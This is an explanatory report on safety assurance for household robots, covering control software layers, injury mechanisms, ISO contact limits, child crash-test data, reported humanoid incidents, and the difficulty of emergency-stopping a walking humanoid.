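# Safety Assurance of General-Purpose Household Robots

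## What is a general-purpose household robot, and what is safety assurance?

A general-purpose household robot is a mobile robot with at least one arm, intended to do many different chores in unfamiliar homes. A user asks for a task in ordinary words, aloud or in an app, and the robot attempts it. Safety assurance means giving people good reason to believe that a machine will not injure anyone. Engineers look for ways the machine could cause harm, build protections against them, and gather evidence that the protections work.

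For a household robot, much of that work concerns the control software, meaning all the software between the sensors and the motors. Some of it is written code, with instructions that an engineer can read. Some is learned, in neural networks that get their behaviour from training on examples and contain no readable rule about, say, hot tea and dogs. A robot strong enough to be useful in a kitchen has a good deal of safety-critical software, which is software whose failure can injure or kill someone.

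### From vacuuming a floor to tidying a kitchen

The household robot most people know is the robot vacuum cleaner. It weighs a few kilograms, stays on the floor and has no arm. Its designers can list the few things it does and the few ways it can hurt someone. When something goes wrong, cutting power to the motors nearly always makes it safe.

Tidying a kitchen is different because nobody can list the necessary movements in advance. The robot has to move between counter, table and cupboards, pick up glasses, knives and perhaps a hot pan, and find a place for each. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the right movement also depends on facts that an object's outline does not reveal, such as whether a cup near electronics is full or whether a dish near a microwave is metal or plastic. People and animals also wander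 through the workspace. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a four-minute dishwasher demonstration in which the Californian company's humanoid closed a drawer with its hip and lifted the dishwasher door with its foot. Any part of such a robot's body may therefore be moving as part of its task when a child walks up.

### One errand, from words to motors

To respond to a request such as "bring me the tea", a household robot has to turn words into movement. Tsai and colleagues divide this process into perception, a stored representation of the robot and its surroundings, planning, and motion control. A robot need not have a separate module for each, though for decades robots usually did. *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, a white paper from a new nonprofit called the Physical AI Safety Institute, describes how large learned models are now replacing such pipelines. Fetching the tea still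 involves the same kinds of work, which run at very different speeds.

The first stage is perception. A learned speech model turns the words into text, usually within about a second. Cameras typically take around 30 images a second, and learned vision models use them to pick out the mug, the table and the person in the armchair. Hand-written code collects these images and the readings from the joints, timestamps them and passes them on.

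Planning is slower. In Figure's robots, it is the job of System 2, a vision-language model, which is a network trained on images and text. System 2 breaks the errand into steps, such as walking to the counter, picking up the mug and carrying it to the armchair. In the original 2025 Helix, it ran about seven to nine times a second, according to VIPS's *Figure Helix (Figure 02)*, a model summary on a teaching site. It steers the next component with a set of numbers rather than text, so an engineer can't check the plan at this point by reading it.

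Figure's System 1 then takes images from cameras in the head and palms, touch readings from the fingertips and the positions of the joints, and issues targets for every joint 200 times a second. Figure calls the whole arrangement a vision-language-action model (VLA), which is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. One popular way to build a VLA, which the Physical AI Safety Institute describes, starts from a finished vision-language model. Developers redefine the least-used entries in its vocabulary as movements. They then train the model further on recordings of people steering a robot by remote control, with the camera images and the matching instruction, until it responds to a scene and a request with the movements a person would have made. Because the model learns from these recordings, developers don't have to write a rule about hot liquids.

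The lowest layer, motor control, keeps the robot upright and turns joint targets into motor commands. Figure's System 0 does this 1,000 times a second. It is also a learned network, fairly small at ten million parameters, and Figure trained it entirely in simulation to reproduce more than 1,000 hours of human motion. It replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++, where an engineer could look for the mistake behind a balance problem. The remaining written code is ordinarily the firmware in the motor drives, which regulates the current thousands of times a second, and any limits and checks the maker has put around the networks.

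These speeds affect how soon the robot can react to someone in its way. A mug of tea travelling at one metre per second moves a millimetre between two updates of System 0, five millimetres between two of System 1, and about 12 centimetres between two of System 2. If only System 2 can distinguish a crawling child from a cushion, the mug may travel those 12 centimetres before the plan changes, plus whatever distance it covers during the computation. Other designs are slower. NEO, a humanoid from the American company 1X, can use a model that first generates a short video of how the task should look and then converts the video into movements. SMARTmania, a Czech technology site, reports that this takes 12 seconds of computing for five seconds of movement. If the robot plans from a camera image taken at the start, that image is 12 seconds old by the time the robot moves, long enough for a cat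 to have come in from another room.

Sometimes a person plans and steers the robot's movements. For a chore that NEO has not learned, the owner can schedule a session with a 1X employee in the United States, who sees the home through two cameras in the robot's head and moves its body with a virtual-reality headset. The owner has to grant the operator access, and lights at the robot's ears change colour while the operator is connected. Owners can also steer the robot from anywhere in the world. A human operator can recognise a toddler without training data, but needs roughly a quarter of a second to react, and the network connection adds further delay. The protections have to work whether a learned controller or a person is moving the 30-kilogram robot.

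### Where the machines stand in December 2026

NEO is for sale, but the most recent reports place it in the homes of 1X's employees, not yet in customers' homes. 1X advertises early access for $20,000, with delivery in 2026, and a later subscription at $499 a month. Production at its Californian factory began at the end of April. SMARTmania reports that employees got the first robots and that some American customers are due to receive theirs before the end of the year. heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* gives the same target. Market Business News still described the deliveries as company plans after 1X's rival Figure had published its September results.

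NEO will do only modest tasks without remote help. According to The Robot Report, 1X promises that from the first day it will open doors for guests, fetch items and turn off the lights. The tea errand is close to these tasks, although 1X blocks cooking altogether at the start. In one early press trial, the robot took over a minute to get a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one garment, and it nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher. A person in a headset controlled it throughout, so an autonomous planner did not cause the near-fall.

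Figure has no household robot on sale, but it has published the more informative test. On 17 September 2026 it released results for Helix 2.5, the successor to Helix 02, from 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Its chief executive, Adcock (2026), wrote that the company had rented the homes for the test. The robot had three chores: put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, fold towels and put them in a basket, and make a bed. Figure had collected no data in those homes, and it kept the test toys, towels and bedding out of the training data for these chores. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes the scoring rules, which Figure set beforehand. There was no partial credit, each step had a time limit, and a trial counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety.

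The comparison model had the same architecture and the same training on the three chores, but started from random weights. Helix 2.5 had first learned from Index, Figure's large collection of videos of people going about everyday activities. Park (2026), in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, copied out the counts from Figure's chart:

| Chore | Comparison model | Helix 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
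| Folding towels | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Tidying toys | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Making the bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure's text gives the comparison model 9%, its chart 8%; the counts work out at 8.3%. Either way the gain is large, and the all-or-nothing scoring makes 56% look worse than the robot's handling of single objects probably was. If each of 14 toys had the same independent chance of reaching the basket, a 40% rate for the whole room would correspond to about 94% per toy. (The chances are surely not independent, so this is only a rough guide.)

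The trial provides limited evidence about general-purpose robots for two reasons. Figure tuned a separate version of the model for each chore, so no single controller did all three. Apart from the rule about stepping in, the scoring also covered only toys, towels and bedding, not how the robot behaved around children or pets. According to Market Business News, Figure itself cautions that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved. Figure's longest published period of paid work was in a BMW factory, where an earlier model handled sheet metal for about 1,250 hours. BMW put up additional safety barriers and partitions for that pilot, which would be impractical in a family home.

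### The vocabulary of safety engineering

Safety engineers use a handful of ordinary words in narrow senses, and the tea errand is enough to fix all of them.

A **hazard** is a state of the robot and its surroundings that can lead to harm. A robot carrying an open mug of hot tea past a toddler is a hazard, while the same mug sitting at the back of the counter hardly is. **Risk** combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. Putting a lid on the mug makes a spill less likely, and letting the tea cool makes a spill less serious, so both reduce the risk without changing the robot's route.

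A **safety function** is a specific action that controls a hazard. In the tea example, it might be slowing down and stopping without tipping the mug when a person comes within a set distance. The action should end in a safe state, a condition the robot can maintain without endangering anyone. Such a state is easy to picture when the robot is still and the mug is on a table, but harder when the robot is in mid-stride.

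**Functional safety** is the part of safety that depends on control systems working correctly or failing safely. NEO's soft body makes a bump less painful even when the robot has no power, so it contributes to safety but not to functional safety. The slow-and-stop function is part of functional safety because it needs a sensor to detect the toddler, software to react, and motors to carry out the software's commands.

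An **integrity level** is a grade that specifies how dependable a safety function must be, or how rigorously engineers must develop it. Different standards use different scales, abbreviated SIL, PL, ASIL and DAL. On the PL scale for machinery, which runs from a to e, level d allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. 1X's factory can initially build up to 10,000 robots a year. If 10,000 robots each carried hot drinks for an hour a day, a failure rate of one per million hours would mean one failed safety function across the fleet every 100 days on average. An injury would still require a child to be in the way at that moment, but a large fleet creates many chances for that to happen.

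A **safety case** is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The stated use limits what the argument shows. An argument that a robot is acceptably safe carrying hot tea in a flat with two adults could be sound and still give no support for letting it do so in a home with a crawling one-year-old.

### Completing tasks, rarely failing, and hurting nobody

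People who discuss household robots often conflate three claims: that the robot completes its tasks, that it rarely fails, and that its failures do not hurt anyone. The Helix 2.5 trial is good evidence that a robot can complete whole chores in unfamiliar homes. To say that a robot rarely fails is to make a claim about months of ordinary use. Figure does not make that claim, and could not support it with 183 failures in 420 trials. A towel left on the floor and a human intervention to protect someone each counted as one failed trial, so nobody can tell from the success rate how many of the 183 failures were dangerous.

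A little arithmetic shows how far the claims can come apart. The chance that an errand injures someone is

P(injury) = P(failure) × P(injury given failure) + P(success) × P(injury given success).

A robot can be much better at completing errands than another and still be much more dangerous to have near a baby. Suppose neither of two robots hurts anyone when it succeeds. The first fails 44 errands in 100, but always harmlessly, by putting the mug down and giving up. The second fails only one errand in 1,000, but one in ten of those failures spills hot tea on someone. It would therefore scald someone once per 10,000 errands, or about once every 1,000 days at ten errands a day.

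The last term of the formula is easy to forget because a robot can deliver tea on time and still injure a cat on the way. Tsai and colleagues make a related point about software checks: a robot may understand a request correctly and still carry it out unsafely, because the rule it applies doesn't account for a dog or because the approval relied on an outdated observation. They want protection to hold even when the robot cannot do what someone asked.

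Better robots may not solve all of these problems by themselves. The Physical AI Safety Institute notes that research papers typically report success rates of around 80 to 90% in controlled benchmarks, and it expects developers to fix ordinary failures because consumers will not accept robots that fail so often. It worries more about models that do well in tests and then cause unexpected harm in use. Its expectation seems right for chores, since a buyer will notice unfinished laundry within the week. But if a robot had a one-in-10,000 chance of scalding someone, most buyers would see nothing wrong for years, and the maker would find the fault early only by looking for it.

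## How could a household robot hurt someone?

A household robot can hit a person, trap a hand or foot, fall on someone, or drop or spill what it is carrying. It can also hurt someone through an object it never touches.

### Five routes to an injury

The simplest way a household robot could hurt someone is by colliding with them. A moving robot has kinetic energy of ½mv², where m is its mass and v its speed. A 30-kilogram robot (NEO's weight) walking at 1.4 metres per second, an ordinary adult pace, has ½ × 30 × 1.4², or about 29 joules. A three-kilogram bag of flour dropped from a metre lands with the same energy. An arm swinging forward would add to the robot's total, which is calculated here as if every part moved at the same speed.

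A robot can injure someone by trapping them even when it moves very slowly, because trapped fingers can't give way as a person bumped in the open can. Figure's humanoid has pushed a drawer shut with its hip. If a 30-kilogram robot did the same with half its weight behind the push, it would press on a child's fingers caught in the drawer with about 147 newtons, however slowly it moved.

A falling robot releases far more energy than a walking one, because gravity supplies it. A robot with its centre of mass at height h releases mgh on the way to the floor. If h is 0.9 metres, a 30-kilogram robot releases about 265 joules and an 80-kilogram one about 700. These figures assume that the centre of mass drops the full 0.9 metres and that neither the motors nor the furniture absorb any energy. A person underneath shortens the drop, so the lighter robot would have released about 177 joules by the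 time its torso landed on a crawling child whose back was 30 centimetres off the floor.

*Toward Machine Risk Perception* (Wen, 2026) sorts 126 hazardous events between people and humanoid robots into twelve groups. The largest group was falls onto a person (18 events), followed by strikes by an arm or torso (15), crushing or pinching during a handover (12), and dropped objects (11). These counts are a poor guide to how often each accident happens, because the events came from research papers, company demonstrations and YouTube videos of industrial tasks, and videos probably overrepresent dramatic accidents such as falls. The timing of warning signs may be more informative. In about 73% of the accidents, at least two signs, such as a slipping foot and a lurching torso, overlapped within 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, which leaves a bystander little time to step aside.

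A robot's load can hurt someone even if the robot stays well away. A two-kilogram frying pan dropped from one metre lands with about 20 joules of energy. Hot drinks injure mainly through heat. A quarter of a litre of tea at 80 °C releases about 45,000 joules as it cools to body temperature, and although most of the tea might run off, a small part of that heat is enough to scald. Braking can cause a spill. Tsai and colleagues cite a test in which a fixed arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds, tilted the water by 22.3 degrees and spilled it. When the controller accounted for the moving liquid, the arm took 0.87 seconds to stop and the tilt fell to 5.3 degrees. For a robot walking at 1.4 metres per second and braking at a constant rate, the extra 0.14 seconds would add about ten centimetres to the stopping distance.

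Harm that a robot causes through other objects is the hardest to foresee. Tsai and colleagues imagine a robot asked to move a desk lamp whose cord has caught around the handle of a glass pitcher near the edge of the table. The robot plans a path that keeps its arm well clear of the pitcher, and follows it exactly. As the lamp moves away, the cord tightens and drags the pitcher off the table. A full pitcher weighing 1.5 kilograms, falling from a 75-centimetre table, hits the floor with about 11 joules of energy and leaves broken glass where a child may crawl.

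The robot would have passed every check on the distance between its arm and the pitcher. Recognising lamps and pitchers more reliably wouldn't help much either, because the danger comes from how the cord runs between them. The robot might not notice that the cord passes around the handle, or it might notice and still wrongly predict what pulling will do. If the cord is partly hidden, Tsai and colleagues want the robot to look from another angle or ask the user before moving anything. They also propose testing whether the robot's behaviour changes when the cord takes a different route but the request and the positions of the lamp and pitcher stay the same. Because the example is a thought experiment, it shows that a sound collision check can miss an injury, but not how often that would happen in a real home.

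### How much contact can a body take?

Industrial robot engineers already have numerical limits for contact with people. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification, caps the force and pressure on each region of the body at roughly the point where pressure begins to hurt. In 2025 the limits were copied unchanged into an annex of the industrial robot standard ISO 10218-2. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, trace the limits to a study in which University of Mainz researchers pressed a probe against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when each person first felt pain. Some of the limits also rest on an earlier search of the injury literature, described in *Medical/biomechanical requirements* from DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers. The Mainz tests used slow, sustained contact. For contact lasting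 less than half a second, the specification allows at least twice the force, because tissue tolerates a brief load better.

A controller needs a speed limit rather than a pain threshold, so the specification converts one into the other. It treats tissue as a spring of stiffness k, in which a force F stores energy F²/2k. It treats the robot and the body part as two lumps with masses m_R and m_H. Part of the robot's energy goes into pushing the body part away, so only the reduced mass counts:

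μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H)

Setting ½μv² equal to F²/2k gives the highest permissible speed, v = F/√(μk).

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) lists the force limits, stiffnesses and body masses. The table below applies them to a 30-kilogram robot and doubles the force limits for brief contact. It assumes that the robot is rigid and strikes with its whole mass, which overstates the danger from a soft-bodied robot such as NEO.

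| Part of the body | Force limit, sustained | Energy limit, brief contact | Energy into tissue at 1.4 m/s | Highest speed within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 140 N | 1.6 J | 16.8 J | 0.43 m/s |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 2.4 J | 16.8 J | 0.53 m/s |
| Hand | 140 N | 0.5 J | 0.6 J | 1.33 m/s |
| Lower leg | 130 N | 0.6 J | 21.0 J | 0.23 m/s |

A free hand can tolerate a faster impact because it is light and moves out of the way. The lower leg of a standing person cannot move away as easily, so the specification treats it as having the whole body's mass of 75 kilograms. If the hand is trapped, the same robot would have to move at less than 0.1 metres per second to stay within the limit for sustained contact.

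A robot walking into someone's chest would exceed the energy limit in ISO/TS 15066 about elevenfold, but it wouldn't necessarily break a rib, because the limits mark the onset of pain and injury starts at higher levels. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) point out that the limits apply only to blunt contact. They also found that the specification's definitions conflict for a brief blow to a trapped hand, so one engineer may double the force limit where another doesn't, and both can cite the text.

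### Toddlers and frail people

The volunteers behind these numbers were healthy adults. *Human-Robot Collaboration* (Behrens and Pliske, 2019) describes follow-up studies at the German research institute Fraunhofer IFF, which were needed because most of the limits in the first edition were provisional. Volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones while a pendulum struck them a little harder each time, until they said stop. Doctors first screened them for conditions that might put them at risk. The rig could reach every test point on people between 1.65 and 2.10 metres tall. The doctors ruled out tests on the neck muscle because a blow there might make a volunteer lose consciousness and fall.

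Force limits differ by body part, so a person's height alone can change which limit applies. A robot hip that touches an adult's thigh, where the sustained limit is 220 newtons, may touch a one-metre-tall child's face, where the limit is 65 newtons. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017) tells firms to design the workplace so that a robot cannot touch anyone's head, and says it must not knock the operator over. Nobody can lay out a living room to keep a toddler's head out of a robot's reach, and the guidance expressly excludes household robots.

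*Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children* (Paez-Granados and Billard, 2022) describes collisions between a mobility robot and a child dummy one metre tall and weighing 15 kilograms. The robot weighed 60 kilograms unloaded and 133 kilograms loaded. At 3.1 metres per second, the chance of a serious chest injury to the child was 32% with the unloaded robot and 51% with the loaded one. At 1.0 and 1.5 metres per second, which are closer to a robot's pace indoors, the head and chest readings showed no significant risk of serious injury.

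The fall after the bump was often worse than the bump itself. Hitting the concrete floor would have caused a serious head injury in 7 of 14 trials with the child dummy and in one adult fall in three. A dummy cannot put out its hands and carpet is softer than concrete, so these figures are probably too high for a healthy adult at home, though they may not be for an 85-year-old with poor balance. Age also affects the risk from the bump itself. Tests with the adult dummy gave a 15% chance of a broken shin at 1.5 metres per second, and the paper's multiplier of 1.89 for women over 70 would raise that to about 28%.

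Paez-Granados and Billard also ran simulations, in which the risk of skull fracture for children aged 3 to 12 reached 5% at 1.41 metres per second, almost exactly the walking speed used above. Their model predicts concussion in small children at only 0.15 metres per second, which is hard to reconcile with the dummy's low readings at 1.0 metres per second. Neither result alone is a sound basis for a speed limit in homes. Still, both the simulations and the falls suggest that a robot that stays within the pain limits for an adult worker could seriously injure a child.

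### The incident record

The public record for 2025 and 2026 contains minor injuries and many near misses. In a mid-2026 Wall Street Journal report, republished by Mint, makers of humanoid robots said they knew of no case in which a humanoid had seriously hurt or killed someone. News reports up to early November 2026 describe more kicks and falls but no serious injuries.

Most of the people hit by robots in these incidents were watching a show. Futurism's *Robot in Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Small Child* describes what appears to be a G1, a 35-kilogram humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, kicking a child in the stomach at an event in Xinjiang in June 2026. The child doubled over in pain, but the newspaper Shanghai Daily reported no serious injury. Earlier that year, another G1 lost its balance in front of a crowd, thrashed on the ground and gave a man a nosebleed. Mint's *When humanoid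 robot fell during Kung Fu China demo* (2026) reports that a Unitree robot at a show in Shaanxi on 21 March spun round with its arms swinging and hit a boy in the face. Infobae's *Cinco casos en los que un robot atacó a un humano* (2026) describes what seems to be the same event and adds that the robot's arm grazed a second child.

The autumn brought several cases without a reported injury:

- In September a humanoid kicked the remote control out of its engineer's hands during a demonstration in China. Khaama Press reported that neither the authorities nor the developers had announced a cause.
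- In a shop in Saratov, Russia, a humanoid advanced on a customer who had pushed it, kicking as it went, until two employees restrained it. Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* (2026) notes that programming, contact sensors or a remote operator could each explain the movements.
- In October a G1 at the robotics conference IROS kicked a small hopping drone out of the demonstration area. Libero's *Il calcio improvviso e il drone che vola via* (2026) reports that the footage does not reveal what triggered the kick, and that neither manufacturer had commented.

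Infobae attributes most recent incidents to faults in software or calibration, which may well be right, but these accounts cite no published investigation of any of the cases above. The case on Infobae's list with an official explanation dates from 2023, when a factory robot at Tesla pinned an engineer after someone forgot to switch it off. For 2025 there is mainly a former Figure engineer's allegation, made in a lawsuit, that the company's robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull.

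The lack of serious injuries is weak evidence that the robots are safe at home. NEO has so far gone only to employees, and most of the incidents above happened in public, often with an operator nearby. Nobody can calculate an injury rate without knowing how many hours robots spend close to people.

### More chores, more hazards

Tsai and colleagues argue that as robots attempt a wider range of chores, they enter more kinds of hazardous situation, and that nothing ensures their protections extend to the new ones. A robot that serves tea, for example, could scald someone, which a robot vacuum cannot do. Twenty objects make 190 pairs that could interact as the lamp and the pitcher do, and a hundred objects make 4,950. Nearly all of those pairs are harmless, but the robot needs some way to identify the ones that aren't.

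The strength a robot needs for household chores can also hurt someone. A columnist in Mint (2026) observes that a robot that can't use force can't carry a suitcase. Holding up ten kilograms of shopping takes 98 newtons, more than the 65 newtons that ISO/TS 15066 allows a robot to exert on a person's face.

A more capable robot might have fewer accidents per chore than a clumsier one, since the skill it needs to untangle a cord could also help it spot the danger to the pitcher. Injuries therefore won't necessarily become more frequent as robots improve, but the range of possible injuries still grows, and so does the list of things someone has to check. A maker can shorten that list by blocking tasks, as 1X does with cooking, but this makes the robot less useful.

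### Light, soft, weak and wheeled designs

Designing a robot's body to be harmless reduces the danger from its software, but how much depends on how the robot could hurt someone.

Making a robot lighter helps most when it falls, because the energy of the fall shrinks in proportion to the robot's mass. It helps little when the robot hits someone's head. Against a head of 4.4 kilograms, halving the robot's mass from 60 to 30 kilograms lowers the reduced mass only from 4.1 to 3.8 kilograms, and the energy that reaches the head by about 6%. In simulations by Paez-Granados and Billard, the robot's mass likewise made little difference above 20 kilograms. The risk dropped substantially only below 10 kilograms, and a robot that light would have trouble carrying a full laundry basket.

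Soft covers spread the load of an impact. In the same simulations, a rubber-like surface cut peak head acceleration by up to 82%. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) reports that, in real falls, soft protectors reduced the area of a humanoid's surface under more than 10 megapascals from 674.8 to 142.6 square centimetres. That helps protect the robot. But a preliminary table from Fraunhofer IFF (2019) lists a pressure threshold of 130 newtons per square centimetre, or 1.3 megapascals, for the forehead, so a contact well below 10 megapascals could still hurt a person badly. DGUV requires a limit on force even for padded robots, because a soft surface can still overload the tissue underneath.

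Makers can also change how a robot falls. A learned controller described in *SafeFall* (2025) cut the peak force between robot and ground by 68.3% compared with continuing to walk through the impact. It does this partly by extending an arm to shield the robot's head and hands, but the arm could hit a child standing in its way. The German company Neura Robotics has an 80-kilogram humanoid that collapses onto itself if it cannot recover its balance, its founder told the Wall Street Journal. That should shrink the area in which the robot can land on someone, but a toddler holding its leg would still be inside that area.

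Wheels are a more thorough safeguard against falling. Dexmate, a Californian start-up, puts its robot's battery and electronics in the base, so the robot is unlikely to topple on a level floor. Cutting its power is also less likely to make it fall than it would be with a legged robot. The machine in the crash tests also had wheels, but its low speed, rather than its wheels, protected the child dummy's head and chest.

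A weak robot can't crush much, which prevents most trapping injuries. But Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* quotes Roberta Nelson Shea, a specialist in robot safety compliance, asking whether a "wimpy" robot is acceptable if it is handling a knife. The pitcher poses the same problem, because dragging 1.5 kilograms across a table with a friction coefficient of 0.3 takes about four newtons, far below any force limit in the specification.

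A slow, padded, low-powered robot on a heavy base would be much less likely to injure someone by falling on them, crushing them or bumping into them. It could still pour hot tea on a baby or pull a pitcher off a table. The energy in these accidents comes from the hot tea or the falling pitcher rather than the robot's own movement, so preventing them depends largely on the control software.

### When software is safety-critical

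Some parts of that software deserve more attention than others. A practical test is whether a fault in one part could injure someone with no other barrier in the way.

The network that keeps a walking humanoid upright is clearly safety-critical. If it fails beside a toddler, there may be nothing else to stop 30 kilograms of robot from falling. A single program can be safety-critical for one hazard and not for another. The planner's choice of arm speed may not be safety-critical if a separate limit in the motor drives holds the arm to a safe speed whatever the planner commands. The limit is then the safety-critical part. But the same planner also determines where the robot moves the lamp, and if no other component checks the cord, a planning fault can leave broken glass on the floor.

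A barrier counts only if it still works after the fault occurs. Two checks that rely on the same camera image can both miss the same child. A bystander's reflexes also offer little protection. In *Beyond human imitation*, David Brandt, technology chief at Universal Robots, notes that a person can hardly avoid a robot falling on them from behind, and he rates the severity as high wherever there are children or stairs. Universal Robots sells robot arms and has an interest in making humanoids look risky, but the point about falling from behind is hard to dispute.

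Software that shows the battery level in an app normally isn't safety-critical, since a wrong number on a phone doesn't injure anyone. But if the robot uses the same reading to decide whether it has enough charge to carry a pan of boiling water to the sink, the code that produces the reading is safety-critical.

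## Why is switching the robot off not always safe?

Switching a machine off makes it safe only if it stays harmless without power, as a robot vacuum and most factory machines do. A two-legged robot needs working motors and software just to stand still, and a robot carrying an open cup may need them for nearly a second to stop without spilling.

### The three stop categories

Engineers classify stops by what happens to the power. The categories come from IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, and Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* gives brief definitions:

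- A **category 0** stop cuts the power at once.
- A **category 1** stop brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power.
- A **category 2** stop brings the machine to rest under control and leaves the power on.

wenglor's *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from a maker of industrial sensors, allows categories 0 and 1 in an emergency but reserves category 2 for changes of operating mode. An emergency stop therefore ends with the power off. In category 1, software gets a chance to brake smoothly, but if it crashes, a timer can still cut the power. The usual price is a rougher stop.

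Designers of ordinary machinery treat loss of power as safe because a machine needs no energy or computation to stay off. Industrial arms typically have spring-loaded brakes that clamp shut when the current stops, so the arms don't sag. Many faults, such as a broken wire or a blown fuse, also stop the machine by themselves.

A broken wire can make a walking humanoid fall. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American automation association A3, distinguishes statically stable robots, which stay up without power, from dynamically stable ones, which must balance constantly. ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* reports that experts are drafting ISO 25785-1, a standard for dynamically stable industrial robots. A dynamically stable robot must actively maintain its safe state, which lasts only as long as its balancing software works. A filter that blocks dangerous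 commands cannot replace that software, because a humanoid also falls when it receives no commands.

### A humanoid in a Siemens work cell

In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) set out to find where ordinary safety methods stop working for humanoid robots. The four Siemens engineers put a Unitree G1 in a 3 by 1.5 metre cell, where it walked between two stations along a conveyor, picking up and dropping a one-inch cube. The conveyor fenced off most of the cell, and the open side had a light curtain, a row of beams that detects anything crossing it.

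The engineers divided the emergency stop into detection, evaluation and reaction. Detection used a light curtain, an emergency-stop button and the module that reads their signals. An industrial safety controller handled evaluation, deciding whether to trigger a stop. Reaction began with a radio message to the robot, where a program on the onboard computer commanded the walking software to come to a balanced halt. The robot could not start again until an operator had acknowledged the stop. The G1 also had its own laser-based obstacle stop, but they left it out of the safety argument because nobody had established how reliable it was.

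Siemens's reference design for an emergency stop on ordinary machinery has the same three parts. The reaction part is a pair of contactors, heavy-duty switches that open when their control current stops. Either one can cut the power. Together they fail dangerously about 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ times per hour, or once in roughly 79,000 years of continuous operation. Calculated under a second standard, IEC 62061, their rate is 7.30 × 10⁻⁹, so the figure depends partly on the method. Detection and evaluation add about 5.9 × 10⁻⁹, and the whole chain easily reaches level e, the top of the PL scale.

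The humanoid cell uses a radio link, an ordinary Linux computer with no safety rating, and Unitree's proprietary balancing software instead of contactors. Ding and colleagues give no failure rate for the robot's own stop, because nobody has established how the balancing software behaves under faults or what share of those faults the robot would detect.

That gap matters more than the excellent figures for the other two parts, because the total failure rate is the sum of the three parts' rates. If the robot's own stop failed dangerously once in 10,000 hours, it would contribute about 17,000 times as much to the total as the reference design's detection and evaluation together, so a better light curtain would make no noticeable difference.

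The humanoid's halt also fits the stop categories poorly. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare it to category 1, but warn that someone would first have to verify whether and when the robot removes power. If the G1 stands balancing, its motors stay on. That looks more like category 2, which wenglor rules out in an emergency.

A faster stop is not always safer, because stopping too abruptly can knock the robot over. If the command to stop comes while one foot is in the air, the robot generally has to put that foot down first, so the stopping time depends on where it is in its stride.

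### Twelve lost connections

The published trials covered one kind of emergency, a loss of communication while the robot was moving. The engineers cut the connection in four ways, three times each: switching off the wireless access point, disconnecting its antenna, unplugging the wired link behind it, and stopping the safety controller. In all 12 trials, the G1 came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds.

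The result shows that the fallback can work regardless of how the connection is lost, but 12 trials are too few to show how often it would fail. If the robot had a 22% chance of falling at each stop, it would still get through 12 stops without a fall about one time in 20, so the trials cannot rule out a rate that high at the usual 95% confidence. Ruling out more than one fall per 1,000 stops would take about 3,000 successes in a row, under conditions that match real use.

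A larger gap is that no trial tested what happens when the balancing software itself fails, which is the failure that has no backup. Every trial removed something outside the robot and left its computer, joint sensors and motors working, so more trials of the same kind would not fill this gap. Ding and colleagues also planned trials in which someone breaks the light curtain or presses the button while the robot walks or handles the cube, but they left those results to a later study.

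### How much room a stop needs

Engineers use a formula from the standard ISO 13855 to decide how far a light curtain should be from the danger:

S = K·T + C

K is the speed of an approaching person, which the standard sets at 1.6 metres per second for walking. T is the time from detection to standstill. C allows for how far a hand or arm can reach through the beams before the curtain detects it. The longest times for the Siemens cell were:

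| Stage | Longest time |
|---|---|
| Detection by the light curtain | 11 ms |
| Input module | 10 ms |
| Safety controller's program cycle | 40 ms |
| Radio message | 39 ms |
| Reception on the robot | 20 ms |
| Robot's movement to a balanced standstill | 1,000 ms |
| Total | 1,120 ms |

Ding and colleagues round the total to about 1.1 seconds. The separation is then

S = 1.6 × 1.1 + C = 1.76 m + C.

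A person should therefore be at least 1.76 metres from the hazard when the curtain detects them, which is longer than the short side of the test cell. If the curtain can only detect objects at least 30 millimetres wide, C adds another 13 centimetres.

Even this estimate is optimistic. The table uses the longest radio delay the engineers measured, but the system allows delays of up to 192 milliseconds before it treats the connection as lost. With that delay, T rises to 1.27 seconds and the distance to just over two metres. The robot may also be walking towards the person. At 1.4 metres per second, with steady braking during the last second, it would cover almost another 0.9 metres.

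Many rooms don't have that much free space. The gap between facing kitchen counters is often little more than a metre, and a robot cannot hand someone a mug from 1.76 metres away. A household robot would carry its own sensors and could do without the radio link, but that would save only a few hundredths of a second, because the walking robot itself accounts for nearly 90% of the delay. It could instead approach slowly enough for a bump to be harmless, but it could still fall over.

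### A cup of water without legs

Loads create the same problem for a robot that cannot fall. In *Emergency Stopping for Liquid-manipulating Robots*, Hynninen and Kyrki (2026) ran the water-carrying test that Tsai and colleagues cite. They used a fixed seven-joint arm holding an 80-millimetre-wide container with water 100 millimetres deep, and triggered the stop at about half a metre per second, well below walking pace. Modelling the liquid cut the tilt from 22.3 to 5.3 degrees, just above their 5-degree limit, but lengthened the stop from 0.73 to 0.87 seconds.

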